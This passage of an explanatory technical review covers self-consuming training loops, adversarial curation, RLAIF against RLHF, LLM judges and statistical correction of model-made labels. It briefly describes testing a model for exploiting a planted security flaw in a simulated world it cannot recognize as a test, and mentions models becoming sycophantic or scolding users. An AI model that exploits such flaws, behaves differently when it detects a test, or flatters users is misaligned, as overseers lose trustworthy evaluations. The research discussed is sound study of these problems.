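Several people or models may do the selecting, and some of them may want opposite things. If a selector with reward $r_1$ makes a share $q$ of the picks and one with reward $r_2$ makes the rest, the update for large pools is

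$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}\right]$$

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, use this update to study sabotage. They imagine a company that pays people to pick bad responses on a competitor's platform. If $r_1$ is the reward of the genuine users, the change in its expected value is

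$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[e^{r_1}]-\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]=q\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}(e^{r_1})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_1}]}+(1-q)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_t}(e^{r_1},e^{r_2})}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r_2}]}$$

The first term is the gain from genuine users. The second is positive if the saboteurs tend to pick what genuine users also like, and the loop then still improves. If the covariance is negative, improvement is no longer guaranteed, and Wei and Zhang show that adding real data doesn't restore the guarantee. The sabotage may still fail, because the gain from genuine users may outweigh a small negative term.

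In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) apply the same update to people with legitimate differences. They assume that each of two groups has its own set of nearly ideal responses, that the sets don't overlap, that the first model can write both kinds, and that the loop makes all other responses rarer. Under these conditions, both kinds can survive without any real data. The more each group dislikes the other's favorites, the closer each kind's final share comes to the share of picks that its group makes.

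A case with two answers shows why the groups' dislikes matter. Suppose that each group's favorite has $f$ times the $e^r$ value of the other answer, and the minority makes a share $m$ of the picks. When the minority's favorite has almost disappeared, each round multiplies its probability by $mf+(1-m)/f$. This is greater than 1, so that the answer recovers, only if

$$m>\frac{1}{1+f}$$

To keep its favorite from disappearing, the minority has to make over 45% of the picks when preferences are weak ($f=1.2$), but just over 9% when they are strong ($f=10$). The same thresholds apply to saboteurs whose picks reverse everyone else's preferences, so a small group of them can keep a bad answer in circulation when preferences are strong but achieves little when they are weak.

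Falahati and colleagues repeated the image experiment with selectors who preferred different categories. They measured variety by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one category and 2.30 if the ten categories are equally common.

| Selectors | Entropy of the image categories |
|---|---|
| One | 0.03 |
| Two, making 30% and 70% of the picks | 0.04 |
| Two, making 40% and 60% | 0.79 |
| Two, making 50% each | 1.10 |
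| Five, making 20% each | 1.69 |

A minority that made 30% of the picks had almost no lasting effect. The size of the pools may be part of the reason, since the theory assumes large ones. No response can become more than $K$ times as common in a single round. With pools of two and only two possible answers, the minority's favorite always dies out, however strong the preferences are.

In another test, the team trained the small language model GPT-2 with two target lengths for its answers. The further apart the targets were, the more varied the lengths remained. In a simpler simulation, the model converged on a compromise when the preferences were close together.

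Falahati and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, the final mixture is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise between two parties. Each group's weight is its share of the picks, so the result is only as fair as those shares. If a developer uses one labelling model as the selector, the process has only one set of preferences and lacks the protection of a compromise.

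### Models that train on each other's output

Even well-chosen selections can backfire when several models share data. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that each train on a mixture of real data, unselected output and output that people have selected, some of it from the other model. The proofs assume smooth loss functions with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have. If each model gets enough real data in every round, the pair settles at a stable point. The share of synthetic data then limits how much either model's alignment with its users can differ from what real data alone would give.

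At that stable point, a larger share of human-selected data can make a model less aligned with its own users. Suppose people pick answers from model A that are 1 point clearer but 2 points less detailed. Model B trains on these answers, and its own answers lose 0.9 points of clarity for every point of detail missing from its data. Model A then trains on B's answers. The final change in A's clarity is

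$$1-0.9\times 2=-0.8$$

The people picking for clarity have made model A less clear, although each pick was a sensible one.

Zhang and colleagues observed such a reversal with two image generators, one selected for warm colors and the other for cool ones. They added 2,000 selected images per round to the 8,000 that the warm-color model already trained on. This improved its score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but lowered it when the share was larger. The extra images also reduced the share of real data from 50% to 40%, which may have contributed. Many commercial language models train on each other's output, but it is unclear how often they are this closely linked.

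### New labels in every round

A relabelling loop reduces overoptimization by keeping the reward model's training data close to what the policy currently writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) also tests how best to carry data, reward models and policies from one round of such a loop to the next. The labeller was a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model that AlpacaFarm's developers had fitted to human preferences. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the proxy reward models had 70 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions. The team ran nearly every version with eight random seeds.

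Training the reward model on the pooled preference data from all rounds gave the highest gold scores. Training it only on the latest round's data gave lower scores, as did training it on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data. The sample did slightly better than the latest data alone, so mixing old and new responses seems to help a little. But most of the advantage of pooling probably came from having up to four times as many labels.

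All three approaches did much better than a single round, as long as the policy restarted from the original fine-tuned model each time. The first-round policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200, while the fourth-round policies' scores stayed above zero even at high divergence. The gains flattened after three rounds, as the proxy's scores came close to the gold model's. Some overoptimization remained in the fourth round whatever the team tried.

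A policy that had already overoptimized was hard to correct. When each round continued from the last policy instead of restarting, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its responses were much less varied, which limits how much a better reward model can help, because training can only reward responses the policy still writes. Starting from a blend of the old and new weights worked better but did not correct the worst runs.

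Averaging the scores or weights of reward models from different rounds was at first no better than using the latest model. With larger proxy reward models of 160 million parameters, using the average or lowest score gave results close to those from pooled data.

These results favor relabelling, but only as measured by the gold model, so they can't show whether people would have liked the fourth-round policies better. The policy and proxies were also tiny by current standards.

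### When the judge is the student

Self-rewarding models don't need a separate labeller. The model writes several responses, scores them according to written instructions, and trains on its own preferences, usually with DPO. The updated model then writes and scores the responses for the next round. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2024 and reported gains in each of three rounds. Follow-up work at Meta found that the gains soon level off, because training improves the model's answers more than its judging.

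A simple case shows where gains of this kind have to stop. Suppose a model's judging is no better than its writing, so that it scores an answer higher the more likely it is to write it. If the score is $c$ times the answer's log-probability, the selection update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,e^{c\log p_t(x)}\;=\;p_t(x)^{1+c}$$

If $c=0.2$, a model that starts out writing the right answer 60% of the time writes it 92% of the time after 10 rounds and almost always after 20. If it starts at 40%, the right answer disappears just as fast. A fixed selector multiplies the odds by the same factor each round, but here the factor grows as the model gives one answer more often.

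Suppose the model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 70 questions and a 40% chance on each of another 30, for an average accuracy of 54%. Training on its own scores can raise this to 70%, when it always gives the answer that it was already most likely to give. More of this training can't raise accuracy further, and the model now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

Real models can do better than this if they recognize a good answer more reliably than they write one. A model may write a list with a hot-water step and still notice the problem when it judges the list. Training on its judgments can then improve its writing until it writes as well as it judges. Further progress requires better judging too, and the model's own scores can't be used to check whether its judging has improved.

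Models show a similar limit when they revise their answers without retraining. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports that revision usually stops helping after a few attempts, and that models often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is. The paper attributes this to models giving unreliable feedback on their own work.

### What has to come from outside

Whether a loop keeps improving depends on what information enters it from outside. By the data-processing inequality, a model that trains only on its own output can't gain information about what people want. Selection by a fixed reward model adds the information in that reward model, but once the policy has absorbed it, further rounds only compound the reward model's errors and reduce variety. Retained human data preserve information that the loop would otherwise lose, but add nothing new. To learn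 about the latest policy's responses, the developer needs fresh judgments of them, from people or from another source with information that the loop lacks.

*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a loop along these lines. In each round, the current model helps produce new prompts, a strong labeller whose answers have been verified responds to a limited number of them, and the same base model trains from scratch on all the verified data so far. The labeller is the outside source here, so the loop can improve the model only in ways the labeller gets right.

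The outside signal doesn't always have to be large. In the earlier example, the reward model favors the hot-water list over the short answer by a factor of 1.2 per round. Suppose people choose the short answer 75% of the time, which favors it by a factor of 3. If people make more than 8% of the picks, the short answer can't disappear, because their picks bring it back whenever it becomes rare. If they make more than 23%, the hot-water list disappears instead. These shares are small because people's preference is much stronger than the reward model's error. If people preferred the short answer by a factor of only 1.2, they would have to make more than 45% of the picks just to keep it from disappearing.

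## Results of training on model-made labels compared with human labels

Few experiments compare the two kinds of label in the cleanest way, which is to train one policy on people's choices and another on a model's choices between the same responses, keep everything else the same, and have people judge the results.

### Constitutional AI

The first large test replaced only some of the human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept 135,296 human comparisons of which reply was more helpful, but used a language model for 182,831 comparisons of which was less harmful. For each comparison, the model followed one of 16 written principles, picked at random. One policy was trained on this mix of labels, and another on human labels for both qualities. Crowdworkers then talked with the 52-billion-parameter policies and chose between two replies at each turn.

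At a given level of helpfulness, the crowdworkers found the policy with model-made labels less harmful than the one with human labels. But the first policy also started from a model that the team had already fine-tuned on criticized and rewritten replies, while the second started from a plain pretrained model. The crowdworkers also used a different standard from the people who wrote the human harmlessness labels. Those labelers judged only harm, so they probably often favored replies like "I can't answer that". In the final test, the team told crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objection over an evasive one.

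The experiment shows that a developer can move to a new standard by rewriting a short list of principles. It did not test how well human labels would have done if the raters had also used the new instructions.

Soft labels, taken from the probabilities that the judge gave to the two replies, worked much better than hard labels of 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. Even then, too much training produced models that scolded users or told them "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful prompts.

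### RLAIF against RLHF

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in 2023. They took pairs of Reddit summaries and chatbot replies that people had already compared, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They then fitted one reward model to each set of labels and trained a policy against each reward model. All the reward models and policies used PaLM 2 XS, the smallest PaLM 2 model. Finally, people ranked the responses without knowing the source of each one.

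| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Model-made labels preferred to starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Model-made labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, people rated each reply as harmless or harmful. They rated 88% of replies from the policy trained on model-made labels as harmless, compared with 76% from the policy trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. This measure doesn't penalize refusals, so some of the 12-point advantage could come from more frequent refusals.

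Model-made and human labels conflicted on at least a fifth of the pairs, yet people liked the policies trained on either kind equally well. At best, PaLM 2 L matched the human choice on 78% of summary pairs, 69% of helpfulness pairs and 72% of harmlessness pairs. Human annotators agree with each other on 73–77% of summary pairs, but the model's 78% covers only pairs on which the annotator was confident, so the comparison favors the model.

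Training on labels from a much less accurate model worked nearly as well. PaLM 2 XS agreed with people on only 63% of summary pairs, but people preferred the policy trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues reduced position bias, to which small models are especially prone, by showing the labeller each pair in both orders and averaging the results. The small model's remaining mistakes may have been mostly random, and a reward model can average out random mistakes.

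The model-made labels had an advantage because they were probabilities, while the human labels were single choices. *AlpacaFarm*, which used single-choice labels from GPT-4, found that people preferred the policy trained on human labels.

### Scores from the judge or from a model of the judge

In the usual form of RLAIF, the policy learns from a reward model fitted to the judge's labels, so the reward is a third-order proxy. Lee and colleagues also tried removing that stage and having the judge score each new response during training. The judge gives a probability $P(i)$ to each whole number from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average

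$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i)$$

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. If the judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 8 a probability of 40%, $s$ is 7.4 before rescaling.

With PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both cases, people preferred summaries from the policy trained directly on its scores to summaries from the policy trained on the reward model 60% of the time. This result comes closest to measuring how much summary quality is lost by adding a reward model, because the judge stays the same and only the way its judgments are used to train the policy changes. Comparisons between human and model-made labels also change the source of the judgments.

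The reward model's errors in imitating the judge are probably only part of its disadvantage. Lee and colleagues also point to staleness, since the policy moves away from the responses that the reward model learned from. The judge never depended on those responses. Fresh labels would reduce staleness, so the problem comes from freezing the labels rather than from using a second model.

The judge also worked differently in each case, comparing two summaries to make the labels but rating one at a time to give direct scores. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings of two responses disagreed with a direct ranking of them in 60% of comparisons, for people and AI alike. Position bias can also make the labels less informative. If a small judge nearly always picks the first summary, averaging over both orders gives each summary about 50%, so the label contains almost no information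 about which is better. A judge that rates one summary at a time avoids this problem.

Direct scoring also worked on helpful dialogue, where the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model. People preferred the trained policy to the starting policy 66% of the time. The drawback is that training takes more computation, since the judge has to read every response the policy writes.

A later attempt to compare the two methods on moral questions is harder to interpret. In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small policy on scenarios that people had labelled, which raised its agreement with human labels on questions about virtue from 55% to 79%. Reinforcement learning then lowered agreement to 56% with a distilled reward model and 57% with direct scores. The pattern was the same for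 commonsense morality and utilitarianism.

The study doesn't compare the two methods cleanly, because the distilled reward models learned from Gemini 1.5 Pro's choices while the direct scores came from gpt-oss. The reward models also look faulty. On questions about justice, the reward model preferred the response marked as rejected in 94% of test pairs. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues count this as 94% accuracy, on the grounds that the rejected responses were more detailed. They attribute the policy's failure to its limited capacity, but the same policy had reached 79% after ordinary fine-tuning, so bad rewards seem at least as likely a cause.

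### Labels or answers from a stronger model

A policy can also improve under RLAIF because the developer has brought in a stronger model, whether or not labels are a good way to learn from it. In 2023, developers of many open models first trained them to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them on preferences from GPT-4. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when GPT-4 also writes the answers that the model imitates.

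They kept the prompts fixed and used several base models, including Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek. When a model had been fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's answers, further training on GPT-4's preference labels typically raised its win rate by more than 10 points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers, without any preference labels, did as well or better for every base model. Adding GPT-4's labels after that brought little or no benefit. They got similar results when Claude wrote both the answers and the labels.

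A simulation with 100 possible responses, ranked by quality, shows why this can happen. The student mostly writes responses around the 40th percentile and the teacher around the 80th. Training the student on labels for 500,000 pairs of its own responses improves it, but very few of those pairs contain anything as good as the teacher's typical response, so imitating the teacher works better, even though the teacher's responses aren't the best possible. Training on labels could work better if the student already wrote some responses that were better than the teacher's.

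This criticism doesn't affect Lee and colleagues' finding that human and model-made labels worked about equally well, because both policies started from the same model and learned from the same pairs. But it means that a large improvement over a starting model is weak evidence that the labels were good.

Sharma and colleagues point out that people can often recognize a good answer without having the time or knowledge to write one. That is a reason for developers to keep collecting human preferences rather than pay people to write answers. For a language model, though, comparing two long answers can cost more than writing one.

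### DPO on human labels and GPT-4 Turbo's labels

One experiment found that model-made labels gave better results than human ones. Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024), in *The Paradox of Preference*, used DPO to train two versions of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, one on human preferences and the other on GPT-4 Turbo's preferences from the same data set. They tested both versions on MT-Bench, a set of questions on which GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. The version trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels scored 6.99, and the one trained on human labels scored 6.72. The starting model scored 6.75, so training on the human labels apparently didn't improve it.

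Devanathan and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 favored the policy trained on labels from GPT-4 Turbo, a closely related model, so they had three annotators compare the two policies' answers without knowing which policy wrote them. By majority vote, the annotators preferred that policy's answer in 63 comparisons and the other's in 46, with 51 ties. This supports the original result, but two equally good policies would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight.

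A different part of the study raises more doubt. To test the effect of bad data, the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of the pairs:

| Pairs with swapped labels | Score with GPT-4 Turbo's labels | Score with human labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.99 | 6.72 |
| 25% | 7.01 | 6.73 |
| 50% | 7.08 | 6.70 |
| 75% | 6.98 | 6.58 |

Swapping half the pairs at random removes all information about which response was better. Yet the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels got its highest score under that condition, and the gap between the two columns grew. Something other than label quality must therefore explain much of the gap, whether chance, the training settings or another difference between the data sets.

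The training settings affected the results. DPO on human labels reached 7.18, the best score, after the team tuned the strength of the KL constraint, but they didn't tune the policy trained on GPT-4 Turbo's labels. With identity preference optimization, another training method, human labels scored higher, 5.48 to 5.13, but both policies were much worse than the starting model.

### People against a labeller that is always right

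Researchers who train simulated robots often test new methods with synthetic labels because human ones are expensive. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) checked this practice on a simulated two-legged figure that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips, and the majority choice became the label. The synthetic labeller chose the clip that earned more points from the task's built-in reward function, which the researchers later used to grade the policies.

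This labeller is not a model of human judgments. It applies the official goal exactly, so its labels are right by definition. Even so, the human labels worked better in the first round, when both kinds of labeller judged the same clips. Performance here is a fraction of what a policy earned when it trained on the built-in function directly:

| Task | Human labels | Synthetic labels | How often the labels matched |
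|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 75% |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 58% |

The early clips showed mostly random movement. People often called them equally good, while the synthetic labeller always picked the one with more points, even when the difference was tiny. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that human labels worked better because they included ties. If so, labels that are always right can be worse for training than less accurate ones that show when a difference is small.

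The policies were most similar on running, where the labels matched least, so labellers don't have to agree closely to produce similar policies. But there were only three tasks, and running takes the longest to learn, so the running policies may have looked alike because none of them had learned much yet.

Synthetic labels began to outperform human labels later in training. After the tenth and last round of labelling, the standing policies averaged 0.96 with synthetic labels and 0.61 with human ones. People agreed with each other more in the last round than in the first, so higher agreement did not mean their labels were helping more. For standing and walking, using only the pairs on which people agreed most also gave worse results than using a random selection.

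### When a similar model grades the result

In several of these experiments, the source of the labels or a close relative also graded the policies. That can hide a loss. Suppose that people would prefer the policy trained on human labels in 55% of comparisons. In log-odds, the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy trained on model-made labels is then behind by 0.20. But it has picked up the labelling model's taste for tidy lists, and the grader shares this taste enough to add 0.40 to its score. The grader's verdict is

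$$\underbrace{-0.20}_{\text{what people prefer}}+\underbrace{0.40}_{\text{shared taste}}=+0.20$$

The policy trained on model-made labels appears to win 55% of comparisons, when its true win rate is 45%. Testing on more prompts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt for labelling and grading, so that the policies would be graded by the standard they were trained on. This should have helped RLAIF, which makes it more striking that plain imitation did as well. But imitating GPT-4's answers also makes a model write like GPT-4, perhaps more than training on its preferences does. No people judged the results, so the experiment can't show which method people would have preferred.

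Human graders avoid this problem but can introduce others. If the same group writes the labels and judges the results, the policy trained on human labels has an advantage, as it may have had in *AlpacaFarm*. In Constitutional AI, the change of instructions put the human-label policy at a disadvantage. Human graders can also miss an error that both policies make. If both recommend hot water for the wool jumper and the graders don't know this is wrong, a 50% result shows only that they like the two answers equally.

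Human judges rated models trained on model-made labels above those trained on human labels in Constitutional AI, about equal to them on two of Lee and colleagues' three tasks, and below them in *AlpacaFarm*. These results don't show that model-made labels are consistently worse, but all three experiments used models from 2023 or earlier, on ordinary conversation and short summaries.

### What developers use now

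Documented training recipes rarely compare the two kinds of label directly, so more recent evidence comes mainly from which kind developers choose to use. Among recent open models, Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4 used preference pairs that no person had labelled, while Index SLM used both kinds of label. NVIDIA also combines human preferences from the company Scale AI with feedback from language models for its Nemotron Nano 3, Nemotron-Cascade and Llama-Nemotron models.

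Lambert, whose textbook describes the NVIDIA recipes, says that models have largely replaced people in writing example answers but not in providing preferences. Developers have also found ways to train on a strong model's feedback without asking it which of two responses is better. One is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt, and have a judge check each response against it. If the prompt asks for five museum artifacts, one criterion might be that the response names exactly five. This divides one hard judgment into many easier ones, though a model usually both writes and applies the criteria.

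Another method, on-policy distillation, builds on the same idea as Sharma and colleagues' imitation of GPT-4, but the student writes the response. The teacher then supplies a signal for every token:

$$A_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(a_t)$$

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 40% and the student gives it 10%, the signal is $\log 4\approx 1.39$, and training makes the token more likely. A signal for each token gives the student far more information about its own mistakes than a label on the whole response. Lambert lists Qwen3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the models trained with newer forms of distillation. The method has no separate measure of what people want, so the student moves towards the teacher's faults as well as its strengths.

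Public research doesn't explain why commercial developers still value human preference data so highly when model-made data do about as well in academic studies. The reason may be that the studies mostly cover chat, while companies also care about side effects in real products. Systematic errors in model-made labels can cause such effects without lowering a benchmark score. Human data may also allow finer control over a model's personality, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this.

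Small developers can use a better model's judgments, but developers of the strongest models have no better model to use, which gives them another reason to collect human feedback. Lambert advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as the operation grows.

### Judging research proposals

Models that agree with people about chatbot replies may still judge more difficult work poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal researchers preferred in 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Most other models were close to chance.

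The researchers' 77% agreement came from careful selection. Before discussion, their estimated agreement was only 53%, so a developer who bought quick judgments of such proposals would get labels barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points raised it to 77%.

Fable 5's errors may not be random. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs that compared proposals for different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that compared proposals for the same question. Those 18 pairs matter most for preference training, which always compares two responses to the same prompt. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs the models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers the question. But 18 pairs is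 a small sample, and some proposals appear in several of them.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but both scored near chance on this one. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models.

Both the model and the researchers might have done better in *TASTE* with more time and information. In an online discussion of the test, one reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that the model reasoned in very little text and had no web search. Ordinary labelling has similar limits, because a developer who needs a million cheap labels won't usually pay for a long investigation of each pair.

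### Control over the training data

One argument for model-made data is that it can match human labels at a lower price. Another is that developers can decide what the data contains. They can add situations that rarely occur in human text, vary one detail at a time, and arrange examples from easy to hard. They can leave out dangerous information instead of training a model to withhold it later. If tests show that the model applies a value badly in a new situation, they can generate more examples and train again.

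In Constitutional AI, when policies responded too harshly to harmful requests, Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage this, and the replies seemed to improve. With human labels, a similar change could have required collecting new labels. The principles are also short enough for anyone to read, whereas nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize what a model would learn from them. This makes the goals of training easier to debate, but it doesn't settle who should set them. Bai and colleagues chose their principles informally for research and say that a wider group should develop future ones.

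In the most ambitious version of this idea, a model would be trained almost entirely on generated data instead of human text. Its designers could then test it in a simulated world that differed slightly from the real one. For example, they might include a fake security flaw and check whether the model tried to exploit it. A model with little information about the real world would have more trouble recognizing the test.

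All of this depends on the developer knowing what a model will learn from the data. That can be difficult even when the data set is fully documented. Olmo 3, for example, became more sycophantic after training on preference pairs that contained no obvious encouragement to agree with users.

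## Correcting model-made labels with a small set of human judgments

More labels from the same model don't remove its systematic errors, but a developer can measure those errors by having people judge a few hundred of the pairs the model has labelled. The developer then uses the differences between the human and model labels to correct the rest of the model's labels.

### Measuring the error and subtracting it

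Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer an answer with a list (A) to one without (B). The labelling model picks A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. The developer samples another 500 pairs at random and has both people and the model label them. On these 500 pairs, the model picks A 61% of the time and people pick it 54% of the time. The model's labels overstate the preference for lists by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%.

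In general, if $m$ is the model's label and $h$ the human one (1 for A and 0 for B), the estimate from $N$ model-labelled and $n$ double-labelled pairs is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j-m_j), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-m)}{n}$$

The corrected estimate is right on average, however bad the model is, because the model's expected error on a random sample of pairs is the same as its average error on the full set. Statisticians have called the method prediction-powered inference since 2023, but *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) traces an equivalent method back to 2018.

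The estimate may still be imprecise. With 10,000 model-made labels, almost all the uncertainty comes from the 500 double-labelled pairs, and it depends on how often people and the model disagree. If they disagree on 25% of pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.25-0.07^2}{500}}\approx 0.023$$

or 2.3 points. The 500 human labels alone give an estimate of 54% with a standard error of 2.2 points, so adding 10,000 model-made labels has gained nothing. At 10% disagreement, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. Real labelling models are often closer to the bad case, since those in AlpacaFarm and in Lee and colleagues' experiments disagreed with people on 22–35% of pairs.

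The developer can do better by applying only part of the correction. A tuned estimate mixes the corrected figure, with weight $\lambda$, and the plain human average:

$$\hat p_\lambda=\lambda\,\hat p+(1-\lambda)\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}h_j, \qquad \lambda=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,m)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(m)}$$

At 25% disagreement, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.48 and the standard error is 2.0 points, the same as with 650 human labels alone. With the ideal $\lambda$, the model-made labels can't make the estimate worse. But the developer has to estimate $\lambda$ from the same small sample of human labels, and *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the tuned method can then do worse than human labels alone.

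*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead corrects for how often the model is right on each kind of case. In the example with 25% disagreement, the model picks A on 83% of pairs where people pick A and on 35% of pairs where they pick B. In a simple version of this method, the share $p$ of people who prefer A must satisfy $0.62=0.83\,p+0.35\,(1-p)$, which gives about 56%. The method can also use separate rates for different kinds of response, which helps if the model is reliable on only some of them.

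### The factor-of-two limit

Adding more model-made labels to the example barely helps. If the developer had infinitely many, the tuned estimate would be worth about 660 human labels instead of 650. The limit depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the model's labels and the human ones:

$$\text{equivalent number of human labels}\;\le\;\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no judgments, no other unbiased method that uses only these labels can beat this limit. If people prefer A about half the time and the model's mistakes are equally common in both directions, a model that agrees with people at rate $r$ has $\rho=2r-1$. That gives the following ceilings for 500 human labels:

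| Agreement with people | 500 human labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 65% | 550 |
| 75% | 670 |
| 85% | 980 |
| 90% | 1,390 |
| 95% | 2,630 |

At the agreement rates researchers usually report for preference labels, using a model judge and correcting its labels is equivalent to having 10–50% more human labels. This matches Dorner and colleagues' summary of earlier work on evaluation, where the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

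Their best-known result applies this ceiling to judging a new model that is at least as good as its judge. Suppose the new model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong, and the judge misgrades 10 of the 100 answers. In the most favorable case, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also marks ten right ones as wrong, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label is worth 1.8. Dorner and colleagues prove that this figure never exceeds 2 when the judge grades at least half of the answers correctly, but no more than the evaluated model answers correctly, so debiasing can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

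Results on a multiple-choice benchmark and a chatbot benchmark stayed under 2, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises to 4, so the method is more useful where checking an answer is much easier than writing one.

This limit applies to measuring how good a model is, not to training one. In a preference data set with the two responses in random order, each position wins half the time, so no judge that beats chance meets the theorem's condition. The ceiling of $n/(1-\rho^2)$ has a counterpart in training, where the correlation is between the changes to the policy that the two kinds of label would produce.

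Without correction, a judge can rank models in the wrong order. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's answers as the answer key for Claude Sonnet and several fictitious improved versions of it, made by replacing some of Claude's wrong answers with right ones. The ranking was distorted, although GPT-4 answered 84% of the questions correctly. Fixing a model's answer to a question that the judge gets wrong can't raise the model's score, and it lowers the score if the model had made the same mistake as the judge.

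### Correcting the training loss

A developer who wants to train a policy needs to correct the training signal, not one overall percentage. In February 2026, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, showed how to do this for DPO. Let $d$ be the policy's implicit score for response A minus its score for B. The DPO loss $\ell$ for the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$ if the label is A and $-\log\sigma(-d)$ if it is B. Debiased DPO minimizes

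$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(d_i,m_i)\;-\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}w_j\big[\ell(d_j,m_j)-\ell(d_j,h_j)\big]$$

The first sum is ordinary DPO on the model-made labels. The second estimates how much the loss changes because those labels came from a model instead of a person. When the model and the person agree on a pair, the bracket is zero. When the model picked A and the person picked B, the bracket equals $-d_j$. The correction then adds $w_jd_j/n$ to the loss, and training moves the policy towards B.

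That push stays equally strong however much the policy already favors B. A policy flexible enough to treat each pair separately could therefore keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making $d_j$ more negative. The proofs assume bounded rewards and a limited class of policies, which rules this out. In practice, the developer has to rely on early stopping and on similar pairs in the large set to keep the policy from doing this.

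The weight $w_j$ corrects for differences between the models that wrote the responses. People may have judged responses from an older model, while the labelling model judged responses from a newer one. If the newer model is twice as likely as the older one to write one response in a pair and three times as likely to write the other, the pair gets a weight of six. These ratios can become extreme for long responses, and a handful of pairs could then determine the whole correction. If the newer model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 2% higher than the older model does, the ratio for the response is about 52, and for a pair of such responses it is over 2,700.

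Xia and colleagues bound the gap in reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. Up to a constant, it is at most

$$\frac{1}{\tau\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}}+\sqrt{\nu}\;\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\right)$$

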